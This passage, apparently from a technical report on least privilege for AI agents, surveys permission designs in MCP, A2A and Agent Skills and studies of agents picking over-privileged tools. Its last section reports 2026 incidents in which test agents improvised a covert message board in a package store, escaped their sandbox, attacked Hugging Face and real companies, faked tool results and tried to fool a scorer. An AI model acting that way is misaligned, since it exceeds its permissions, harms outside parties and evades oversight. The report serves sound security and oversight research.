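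The protocol does not define what the engineer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The working draft of the specification states this, and adds that agents must not assume an approval extends to later messages in the same task. An implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension has to define these terms. Two companies could both follow A2A correctly while one treats the approval as permission for a single restart and the other as permission for the rest of the day.

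### Permission fields in Agent Skills

Agent Skills, the format for skill files, declares the least about permissions. Anthropic published it as an open specification in December 2025 with one permissions field, `allowed-tools`, which is optional and experimental. A skill's author uses this field to list tools that the agent should be able to use without further approval.

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user while the skill is active. Despite its name, the field does not limit the agent to those tools. If a skill lists only a file-reading tool, the agent can still call every other tool, subject to the user's ordinary rules. Only the harness enforces the field, and support for it varies between products. People download many skills from public marketplaces, so a stranger may have chosen which tools the agent can use without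 asking.

### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to hold at five levels. The tool inventory level determines which tools an agent can see. The invocation level concerns whether the current step needs the tool the agent has picked. The argument level covers the details of the call, such as the object, recipient, file path or amount. The data level limits how much of the result reaches the model, for example by removing sensitive fields. At the delegation level, an agent working for another agent should get only the authority its part of the job requires.

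| Level | MCP | A2A | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Server may list only the tools that the token permits | Agent may show a fuller card to callers who log in; its tools stay hidden | No limit |
| Invocation | Server checks scopes; hints can inform the harness | Receiving agent applies its own rules and may pause for approval | Field removes prompts for listed tools |
| Argument | Schema limits the form; server may vary scopes by argument | No standard field for the operation or object | No common rule |
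| Data returned | Output schema describes the result; client should check it | Card names formats such as text or images | Nothing |
| Delegation | Token works only at the intended server | Request for approval can pass up a chain; its effect is undefined | Nothing |

MCP has provisions at every level, but many are optional or only advice, and even its strict requirements leave a lot open. Every tool needs an input schema, but the schema may accept any object. Results must match an output schema only if the server declares one. Servers must control access to their tools, but they don't have to use OAuth, and the rule that a token for one server can't be used at another applies only if they do. The data row is the weakest, because an output schema is usually meant to help programs read the result. It could also limit data if, for example, it allowed only a ticket's number and status and the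 client discarded any result containing more.

One level also can't substitute for another. If Ana's agent can use only `show` and `reply`, it satisfies the first level very well but may still send one customer's details to another. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent can combine several permitted results to infer something that no single tool disclosed, so even a system that passed all five checks on every call could reveal too much.

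### A proposal for bounded capabilities

Many entries in the table depend on somebody's interpretation of a call. In *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, Pelov (2026) asks whether protocols could separate the tools that need interpretation from those that do not. The document deliberately proposes no mechanism. It is an Internet-Draft dated 3 July, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 4 January 2027 unless its author renews it.

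Pelov uses "capability" to mean any operation an agent can call, together with the description of its interface. A capability is bounded if schemas fully describe its inputs, results and errors under a contract, so that a program can check whether a call or result conforms without interpreting it. The contract gives the interface a stable identity and specifies what happens if the tool doesn't behave as declared. A dynamic capability has an intentionally open interface, such as one that accepts questions in ordinary language, and only a person or a model can interpret the call. Drift occurs when a tool's observed behaviour differs from its declaration, or when the declaration changes after someone has relied on it. The rug pulls described earlier are examples of the second kind.

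The draft identifies four gaps in MCP. The protocol has no way to declare that a tool's schemas are complete, so a program that checks permissions has to assume they are not. Only the server attests to the tool's behaviour. Declarations have no version number or fingerprint linking the text a reviewer approved to the text in force when the tool is called. Errors are returned as free text, although failures are where an operator most needs fixed rules about what to retry and what to stop.

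Pelov examined the November 2025 version of MCP. The current version, which appeared 25 days after Pelov's draft, limits how long clients may keep a copy of the tool list, which helps them notice changes. However, a tool's definition still has no field for a version or fingerprint, and errors from running a tool are still text for the model to read.

A bounded class would make some checks repeatable, because two programs that compare a call with the same schema will produce the same result. Two models used to judge whether a call is acceptable may produce different results, and those results are hard to audit a year later. Pelov reports building a working prototype with existing components, but the draft gives few details.

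The proposal would do less for least privilege than the word "bounded" suggests because, as Pelov says explicitly, it concerns a capability's interface and not its effects. Deleting a ticket by its number is an ideal bounded capability, and so is overwriting a file in the website example, including the build file through which the agent could email every customer. The draft also counts database queries as predictable operations, but a tool that takes text as its argument and passes it to a database can do almost anything the database allows. A company could use boundedness to detect drift and enforce precise rules about arguments, but it would still have to work out what each permitted call can do.

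### Work on scopes at the IETF

Other Internet-Drafts deal with permissions more directly. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (February 2026) starts from the view that existing scopes cannot express what agents need. It would tie tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes, and keep a record as one agent passes work to another. A service could then reject a token issued for task A if an agent used it for task B. The service could not verify that the agent had described its purpose truthfully, so the declaration is most useful when a person or a trusted program writes it.

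IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (August 2026) aims to reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. The agent would work out the smallest set of scopes that a multi-step workflow needs and request them together, once for each group of services that share an authorization server. Ana would see one consent page instead of two.

This saves her time but loosens the permission, because the agent can already write while it is still reading a stranger's message. The agent must also predict its steps, which suits a fixed routine such as copying appointments from emails into a calendar. An agent that learns halfway through that it needs another tool must ask again, unless it asked for more than it needed at the start. The wish to avoid interruptions encourages asking for too much at the start.

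Either draft may change or disappear, as Internet-Drafts often do. For now, a company that wants permissions tied to tasks has to build them on top of the protocols or buy a product that provides them.

### Consent fatigue and broken workflows

Critics of finer scopes commonly say that people will not put up with them. If the ticket agent handles 200 requests a day and needs Ana's consent for each, she will spend more than half an hour a day on consent pages, at ten seconds per page, and she is unlikely to read the last hundred carefully. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve requests mechanically and to grant broad permissions by telling the system to remember their answer. The extra consent pages would then leave the company with wide permissions and a misleading record that Ana had agreed to every step.

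MCP's specifications also advise servers to request all the scopes an operation needs at once, because requesting them one at a time sends the user through the authorization process repeatedly. The protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed annotations than MCP offers.

The complaint is right about consent pages but weaker as an argument against narrow scopes, since a scope can be narrow without anyone clicking to approve it. The company's ticket system already records which request it assigned to the agent, so it could automatically issue a token for request 4312 and withdraw it when the request closes, leaving Ana to approve exports and deletions. In other cases, a narrow scope requires only one decision. PocketOS needed a single token for managing domains, and an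 option that excluded storage would have added a line to a form.

Broken workflows are a more serious problem. An agent running overnight may stop because it lacks a permission and nobody is awake to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder expected such failures to prompt a complaint, but an agent with a shell might first look for another way to finish. A scope that is too narrow resembles the missing or broken tools that led to so much probing in OpenAI's training runs.

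That is a reason to make refusals clear and provide a way to ask for permission, as MCP and A2A both do, and to ensure the agent can't use stray credentials to get around a refusal. Granting broad scopes is a poor response, because it spares the agent the search only by giving it the excess permission from the start.

Nobody has good figures for how these drawbacks compare. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of permission systems to report wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden of approvals as well as the attacks prevented. Meanwhile, a company can at least count its own consent pages and refusals. If Ana approves 199 of 200 requests, the company should check whether a rule could have approved most of them, and whether she noticed what was different about the one she refused.

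## Fitting permissions to the task at hand

Even narrow permissions leave an agent with choices. Suppose Ana's agent has permission to correct a customer's address either by submitting a form that validates the change or by writing directly to the database. No scope or token check will stop it from using the database for a job the form could do.

### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

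*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice in 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including healthcare, education and databases. Each scenario had one task and six tools, three of them ordinary and three that had wider access or could bypass safeguards. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools sent the change through the personnel system, with its validation and audit log, while one of the more powerful tools wrote directly to the employee database.

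The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. A second call would have worked. The agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

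Most of these choices followed a failure. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and switched after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight models. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, but turned to one too early in 56.6% when there were errors. OpenAI saw something similar in training, where probing was more common when tools were broken or missing.

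The repeat also showed that the original measure misses many escalations, because it does not count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 usually did this, so it scored 18.0% on the measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. This is partly excusable, since an agent cannot know that a retry will work, but it could also report the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reported it, and as a result completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

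General safety training does not seem to help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege choices worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities. Models released since then may choose better, but a rate of 27% after targeted training is a good reason to put some of the limits outside the model.

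### Roles that unlock tools

One way to fit permissions to a task is to give the agent fewer tools at a time. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skilder, a product of the authors' employer. Skilder is an MCP server that groups tools into roles such as "Tier 1 Support" and "Billing Admin", each with its own instructions and limits.

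Before a session starts, the operator fixes which roles the agent may use. The agent first sees four general tools and a short list of these roles. When it asks to learn a role, the server returns the role's instructions and unlocks its tools. Every later call goes to the server, which runs it only if the tool belongs to a role the agent has learned. The agent can learn more roles during the task and keeps the tools from earlier ones. The operator has to trust the server and the list of roles, but not the model.

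Stettler and colleagues tested a simulated version of the server with six models and 13 customer service scenarios. They compared it with an agent that had every tool in one list, and with a coordinating agent that passed work to specialist agents. In one scenario, a user claimed to have verbal approval and pressed the agent to delete accounts. Agents with the full list carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. No agent using Skilder did so, because the session's roles did not include the administrator. Restricting the coordinator's specialists in the same way worked equally well.

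In another scenario, a customer wanted a $1,200 refund and the role's limit was $500. Skilder let no refund above the limit through. But in nine of 60 runs, the agent issued a $500 refund, which its permissions allowed but the customer had not agreed to.

The extra steps made agents less reliable and slower. On four ordinary tasks, agents succeeded in 198 of 240 runs with Skilder and 229 with the full list. Most of the difference came from two models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, that often failed to complete the learning steps. A simple lookup took 9 to 12 seconds with Skilder instead of 3 to 5, but with 225 tools available, the lookup used 9,084 tokens instead of 51,330.

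Learning a role is a weak limit because the agent decides when to do it. An injected instruction could tell the agent to learn any role on the session's list. The list is a firm limit, but the operator sets it before anyone knows how the task will develop. Another test suggests that enforcement matters more than gradual discovery. Stettler and colleagues added a rule that blocked refunds until the agent had offered two alternatives. The rule stopped every premature refund, both in Skilder and with the full tool list. Agents with the full list completed slightly more tasks (27 of 30, compared with 24 in Skilder).

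### Causal gating

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) use a program, rather than the agent, to decide which tools the agent should see at each step. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, needs a contract for every tool that lists what must be true before the tool runs, what becomes true afterwards, how risky the tool is and what authorization it requires. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget.

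1. The program searches for sequences of tools that lead from the current situation to the goal. One such sequence is to find the email, read it, draft a reply and send it.
2. It picks the sequence with the lowest score, where score = number of steps + λ × total risk. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4.
3. It takes the tools from that sequence that could run now and removes any risky ones that lack authorization. Sending email is high-risk and requires a confirmed recipient.
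4. If nothing is left, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply the missing authorization, such as one that confirms the recipient. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tools and asks for outside help.

The number λ sets how many extra steps the program allows to avoid risk. It chooses a harmless sequence over one containing a single high-risk tool if the harmless one has fewer than 4λ extra steps, which means up to seven at the default of λ = 2.

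Iyer and Babu wrote 182 tasks for 100 simulated tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. To test the worst case, they replaced the model with a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction whose tool it could see. Every injection succeeded when all tools were visible, 25% succeeded with causal filtering that ignored risk, and none succeeded with the full method. The program still completed every task. Tests with seven language models gave the same success rates of 25% and 0% for injections.

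These results mostly follow from how Iyer and Babu set up the test. They assume an agent cannot call a tool it cannot see, so hiding the dangerous tool was bound to stop the attack. The 25% is the share of the 80 tasks that they wrote to include a dangerous shortcut. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on attacks written by other people.

With λ at 0.5, the program withheld necessary tools in half the tasks that required authorization, and overall success fell to 89%. When injected text could forge an authorization, attacks succeeded again, 25% of the time, so the protection depends on who can mark a recipient as confirmed. The method also doesn't check arguments, so once the sending tool is visible, the agent could send the reply to someone other than Dana. The extra confirmation steps raised the models' token use by about 17%. Iyer and Babu did not measure delays with real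 services.

### Hidden tools and denied calls

Hiding a tool removes it from what the model reads, but the model can still guess the tool's name and call it unless the system refuses the call. Skilder hides unlearned tools, and its server also refuses calls to them. Causal gating only hides tools and relies on the harness to refuse calls to hidden ones. The distinction also matters for other systems that filter tools at each step, such as AgenTRIM, which Surapani and colleagues describe.

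Even refusing calls to a hidden tool does not block an action if the agent can perform it through an open-ended tool that reaches the same service. If the company hides the ticket queue's `delete` tool but the agent can run the `ticket` command in a shell, the harness registers a deletion only as a permitted shell call. An agent may use the shell this way without bad intent, since the agents that Alier Forment and colleagues tested often chose the command line over their MCP tools.

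Causal gating has no good way to handle a shell, because nobody can list a shell's effects in a contract. The operator could label the shell high-risk, but a single authorization would then allow everything the shell can do.

Limits set outside the harness apply whichever tool the agent uses. *Permission Denied* (2026) presents a framework for testing coding agents under operating-system restrictions on files, network access and administrator rights. Every program the agent starts inherits these restrictions, so a script cannot avoid them by launching another program. The operating system could block the agent's shell from reaching the ticket server. But if the task requires that server, a network rule generally cannot distinguish reading a ticket from deleting one, because both requests go to the same address over an encrypted connection.

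The ticket server can distinguish them. If the agent's credential allows only `show`, a deletion fails whether it comes from a tool, a shell or a script. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a credential the system never issued "cannot be misused", however capable the agent becomes. That is right only if the agent cannot find another credential. PocketOS's agent did find one, so an operator who issues narrow credentials also has to remove the broad ones.

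### IntentCap's leases

A system has to turn the user's request into permissions before it can issue a credential or allow a call for a single task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system that does this with short-lived grants, or leases. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. The text of the PDFs should determine what goes in the spreadsheets, but not which repository receives the issue. A list of allowed tools cannot express this restriction, because the list would have to include the tool for opening issues.

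IntentCap sorts everything the agent reads into four sources, and each field of a lease may come from only one of them. The user's request supplies the goal, objects, destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions, such as skill files, supply the procedure, tool schemas supply the form of the call, and results that arrive while the agent works supply data.

1. A program extracts the user's selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals from the request. These set the most that the agent may do.
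2. A language model proposes a lease for the next action, including the operation, the object, the arguments, the number of uses and an expiry time.
3. A checker, which is an ordinary program and not a model, verifies that every field comes from the right source and that the lease stays within the user's limits. For the repository, it looks for the name in the user's request.
4. If the lease passes, the action runs and uses it up. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent's lease must be narrower still.

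This is a good safeguard against a model granting itself excessive permissions. A PDF with hidden instructions may lead the model to propose a lease for an attacker's repository, but the checker will not find that name in the request and will refuse the lease. The model can therefore be wrong or manipulated without widening the agent's permissions. IntentCap still depends on the checker, the programs that read the request and label the sources, and the software that enforces the leases on tools and in the operating system.

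Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four existing benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events, and gave the right result in 2,554 of 2,556 checks of legitimate behaviour. When they merged the four sources into one, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so separating the sources matters. Because a replay uses recorded actions, it does not show whether a live agent would recover from a refusal and finish its task. They have not yet measured delays, or tested the checker against complete attacks on a running agent or attacks designed to confuse the source labels.

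### Elastic least privilege

IntentCap limits an agent to what the user asked for. Parkinson and colleagues instead propose elastic least privilege, which lets the agent acquire more permissions as it works, at a price. They want to avoid constant approval requests, and cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

The agent starts with a small baseline of free permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent can acquire without a policy change. Within the envelope, the agent can lease permissions for a limited time, and each minute of a lease uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. A ceiling rules out certain permissions and combinations however much budget the agent has. The most important forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something, which is close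 to Willison's lethal trifecta.

In the paper's example, permission to read counts as 1 unit per minute, permission to write as 3 and permission to administer as 9. The credential issuer multiplies the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has. For a combination of three elements, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one and 3 when it has two, and the ceiling blocks the third. Elements still count after their lease ends, because the agent may retain what it read. Repeated requests also raise the final figure.

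The agent sees the price of each option before it chooses, and can save money by giving back permissions early. Suppose it has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It first leases permission to read the code for 1.5 units per minute. Six minutes later it adds permission to write, which brings the price to 14 units per minute, and after another six minutes it releases both. It pays 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units in total. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

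The issuer enforces the ceiling and the budget even if the model ignores the prices. The operator also has to trust the services' own access checks, the stored settings and the log, but can treat the model and the tool servers as hostile. This works only if every credential the agent can use comes from the issuer, so a stray token like the one at PocketOS would defeat it. Parkinson and colleagues have not built the system, and their figures come from a short simulation with prices chosen to make the idea clear.

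### Summarising one repository's issues

The two schemes treat the same task differently. A user maintains a public repository called A, contributes to another called D and owns 48 private ones. The user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in D. One issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Parkinson and colleagues simulate this attack. Zheng and colleagues do not, but the IntentCap column follows from their rules.

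| The agent asks to | IntentCap | Elastic least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in D | Grants it, because the user named D | Grants it free, as part of the baseline |
| Read a related issue in A | Refuses, because only an issue's text mentions A | Grants it free, as part of the baseline |
| Read private code | Refuses, because the user named no private repository | Grants it at a rising price |
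| Open a pull request (a proposed code change) in D | Refuses, because the user approved no changes | Grants it at a price, but refuses if the session has read private code |
| Delete D | Refuses, because the user approved no changes | Refuses, because of the ceiling |

In the simulation, the agent asks for one private repository a minute, and the charge against its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. It obtains eight repositories but does not have enough budget left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for 22 private repositories during a job meant to summarise issues, which ought to look suspicious. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all eight. The ceiling blocks both of the agent's attempts to publish through a pull request.

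The agent still had access to each of eight private repositories that the summary did not require for 11 to 18 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a leak can happen in seconds, so the budget limits exposure but not necessarily harm. IntentCap would have refused access to the first private repository. But it would also have refused access to the related issue in A, which a good summary might need, and the agent would have had to go back to the user. IntentCap fits tasks that the user can specify in advance, while elastic least privilege allows for tasks whose needs only become clear later.

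The agent could bypass either scheme if it had a shell and the user's ordinary GitHub token. GitHub can issue an application tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour, so a company could enforce much of either column today.

### Whether agents respond to visible prices

Elastic least privilege assumes that an agent will choose a lower-cost option if it can see the costs. Parkinson and colleagues tested this part of the idea, without enforcing anything, when they repeated the 544 scenarios. They added a label to each tool description that gave the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10.

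The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that had often used them prematurely. The largest drop was for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1% of scenarios. Labels in the same format that listed response times instead had no such effect, so the models were evidently responding to the information about privilege.

But the labels mostly delayed escalation. Qwen3.5-397B now tried all the ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one, but the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools raised this share to 51.1%, but reduced the share of tasks completed by any means from 96.0% to 90.4%. The labels alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it started calling tools that did not exist.

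In the main test, the labels always gave powerful tools higher costs than ordinary ones, and real labels will be less reliable. When 30% of the tools had random costs, the two models tested still improved nearly as much. This helps an operator whose labels contain honest mistakes, but it also suggests that models would follow a falsified label. As with MCP's hints, the labels have to come from a source the operator trusts.

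### Deciding what a task needs

All these schemes depend on a person or program knowing what the task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* presents an optimistic view of this, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read and turn into permissions. But the text may be vague. If Ana asks her agent to "clean up the old tickets", she could mean tagging them, closing them or deleting them. In their work on SkillScope, Wu and colleagues point out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Surapani and colleagues note that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

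IntentCap gives doubtful text no authority. If Ana pastes in a customer's email that names a repository, the agent cannot use the name until she confirms it. This is safe, but it brings back some of the interruptions that automatic permissions were supposed to remove.

Letting a model interpret each request saves the user time, but the model may grant too little access or too much. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models tested on a benchmark called AuthBench withheld access a task needed while granting access it did not. Anthropic's classifier for reducing permission prompts missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. *AgentCap* (2026) avoids interpreting each request afresh by fixing a policy before the agent runs, based on the tool schemas and task descriptions. People can review such a policy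 in advance, which suits recurring work, but it will not fit a task that nobody expected.

Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent could use either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Neither permission covers everything the other allows, and no smaller permission is enough.

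Xu found such ties in about 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft's services and 3.2% for Google's. These tasks came from the structure of the tables, so rates in real use may differ. Six leading models nearly always avoided permissions that were clearly too large, but in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions they passed over an option that was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

Giving each permission a single number, as in elastic least privilege, would rank the two BigQuery permissions, but the ranking would depend on who set the numbers. A company that mainly fears tampering should choose the read-only permission, while a company that mainly fears leaks may prefer the narrower permission. Xu recommends showing both options to the person who approves the grant.

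## What agents reached from inside test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside companies or people. This happened even though a test environment ought to be the easiest place to match an agent's permissions to its task, since the same people usually choose both the task and the environment. All three organizations were running cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's job is to break into something, and had switched off some of the safeguards that developers use in commercial products.

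In two of the three cases, the agents used internet access that somebody had left open by mistake or granted on purpose, so not all of these cases were escapes.

### A strict definition of sandbox escape

An agent escapes its sandbox when it defeats or bypasses an active technical control to reach something the control should have blocked.

An instruction in a prompt is not a technical control, and neither is an operator's belief that a network block exists, so an agent that connects to the internet over an unblocked connection has not escaped. An agent that uses a permission for a purpose nobody intended has not escaped either, because the control worked as configured. The definition also excludes the cases reported in July 2026 in which trusted programs outside a coding agent's sandbox acted on files the agent had written, much as the build service does with the build file in the website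 example.

Whether an agent escaped does not determine how much harm it did. The definition of escape is mainly useful for deciding what to repair. After an escape, engineers have to strengthen a control or add another. Making the sandbox harder to break will not help if the control was missing or allowed too much.

### OpenAI's package store

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a packaged environment with a shell and other tools. Many tasks need extra software, but letting every container download it from the internet would have been a large security risk, so OpenAI ran an internal package store and gave the agents a shared credential for it. The agents had permission to install packages, and some also had controlled access to web pages. OpenAI intended the runs to be separate from one another.

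On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on documents it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it tried to reach them through the package store. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach either. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes in the store and adding their own.

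The agents did this with the shared credential, without exploiting any flaw. METR explains that the store was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had declared the runs isolated, but nothing enforced the isolation at this point. The store's operators had not thought of the possibility that it could be used as a board, and using it that way was not an escape by the strict definition.

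The board preserved agents' discoveries after their runs ended, which changed what other agents could do. By 26 May, agents had escaped to the internet through a flaw in the store, relying partly on information from the board. A month later, agents used a different flaw to gain administrator rights over the store.

OpenAI had warnings before it discovered the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it offline, and responders discovered the administrator-level intrusion the next day.

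OpenAI then rebuilt the store, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents had set up new boards in the rebuilt store. METR found that posting on the main board required only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI had removed an excessive permission, but the agents could still use the permissions their tasks required to communicate.

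The main model had also been in training while the old board existed. OpenAI believes this training rewarded improvised communication between agents and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model. Rebuilding the store removed the old messages, but the model still tended to improvise ways to communicate with other agents.

### The breach of July 2026

On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store and reached the public internet. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then bypassed those controls through the store. This case clearly meets the strict definition, since the controls had just blocked the agent.

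The agents found credentials online that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. One agent posted 14 of them on the board on 10 July. Over the next three days, agents used credentials like these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gain administrator-level access to a group of connected machines, and download four private code repositories. Along the way, they took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and they stored files in someone's account at another service.

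METR counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and made up at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% participated. Their written reasoning indicates that they knew the attack was outside their task.

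OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to cheat with, while METR concluded from the transcripts that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Each agent had been instructed to use one particular flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without using the flaw, but they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject those answers.

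OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked another company, largely to learn how to fool the nonexistent check. The warning led the agents to look for ways to hide their cheating.

OpenAI's controls did little to limit the damage at Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert from the previous day, and then stopped the evaluation. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

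That alert came from activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Agents running a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator rights without repeating the original break-in.

### How far METR could check

METR's figures are the best independent evidence about the incident, but they depend on data that OpenAI supplied. METR's researchers received a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. They could request more data, which OpenAI provided several times, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the redactions METR points out.

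The count of 1,200 is fairly solid because it comes from a text search, which found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main board between 7 and 13 July. METR believes agents exchanged only a small share of their messages elsewhere. The count of 700 requires more judgement about what counts as taking part.

Findings about motives are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents under study had faked, although every fake that METR found was a small and obvious test.

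METR's investigation focused on the week of the attack. It covered little or nothing of the events of May and June, the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The public has only OpenAI's account of these.

### Anthropic's false statement about the internet

Anthropic's agents reached the internet without bypassing any security controls. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, provided the environment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three incidents across six runs.

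In each run, Anthropic's prompt told the model that its environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have internet access because the two companies had misunderstood each other and neither had noticed the misconfiguration. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic meant to let the models attack only a few fictional machines, but they could try to attack any system on the internet.

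None of these cases was a sandbox escape, because no control blocked the action. The fault was in the declaration. Anthropic had said the action was unavailable when it was not, which is the reverse of Gaver's false affordance.

The false statement also weakened the models' own judgement, which might otherwise have been a safeguard. It gave Anthropic's models a reason to treat every system they reached as part of the exercise, particularly since such exercises often contain realistic details. Had they known they were online, they would have had reason to suspect that an unfamiliar company was real. Anthropic thinks a prompt clearly listing the systems in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these scenarios, and such a prompt would still have left the connection open.

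### Three models and signs of a real target

The three incidents involved different models, and each responded differently when signs appeared that its target was real.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
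| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, and further systems at one of the companies affected | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application | Concluded that the system was real and stopped |

The fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise had the same name as a real web domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked it instead. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

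Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it persuaded itself that the setting was artificial, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. To open an account at the registry, it looked for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. Anthropic says a person would probably have realized from the effort involved that the registry was real. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

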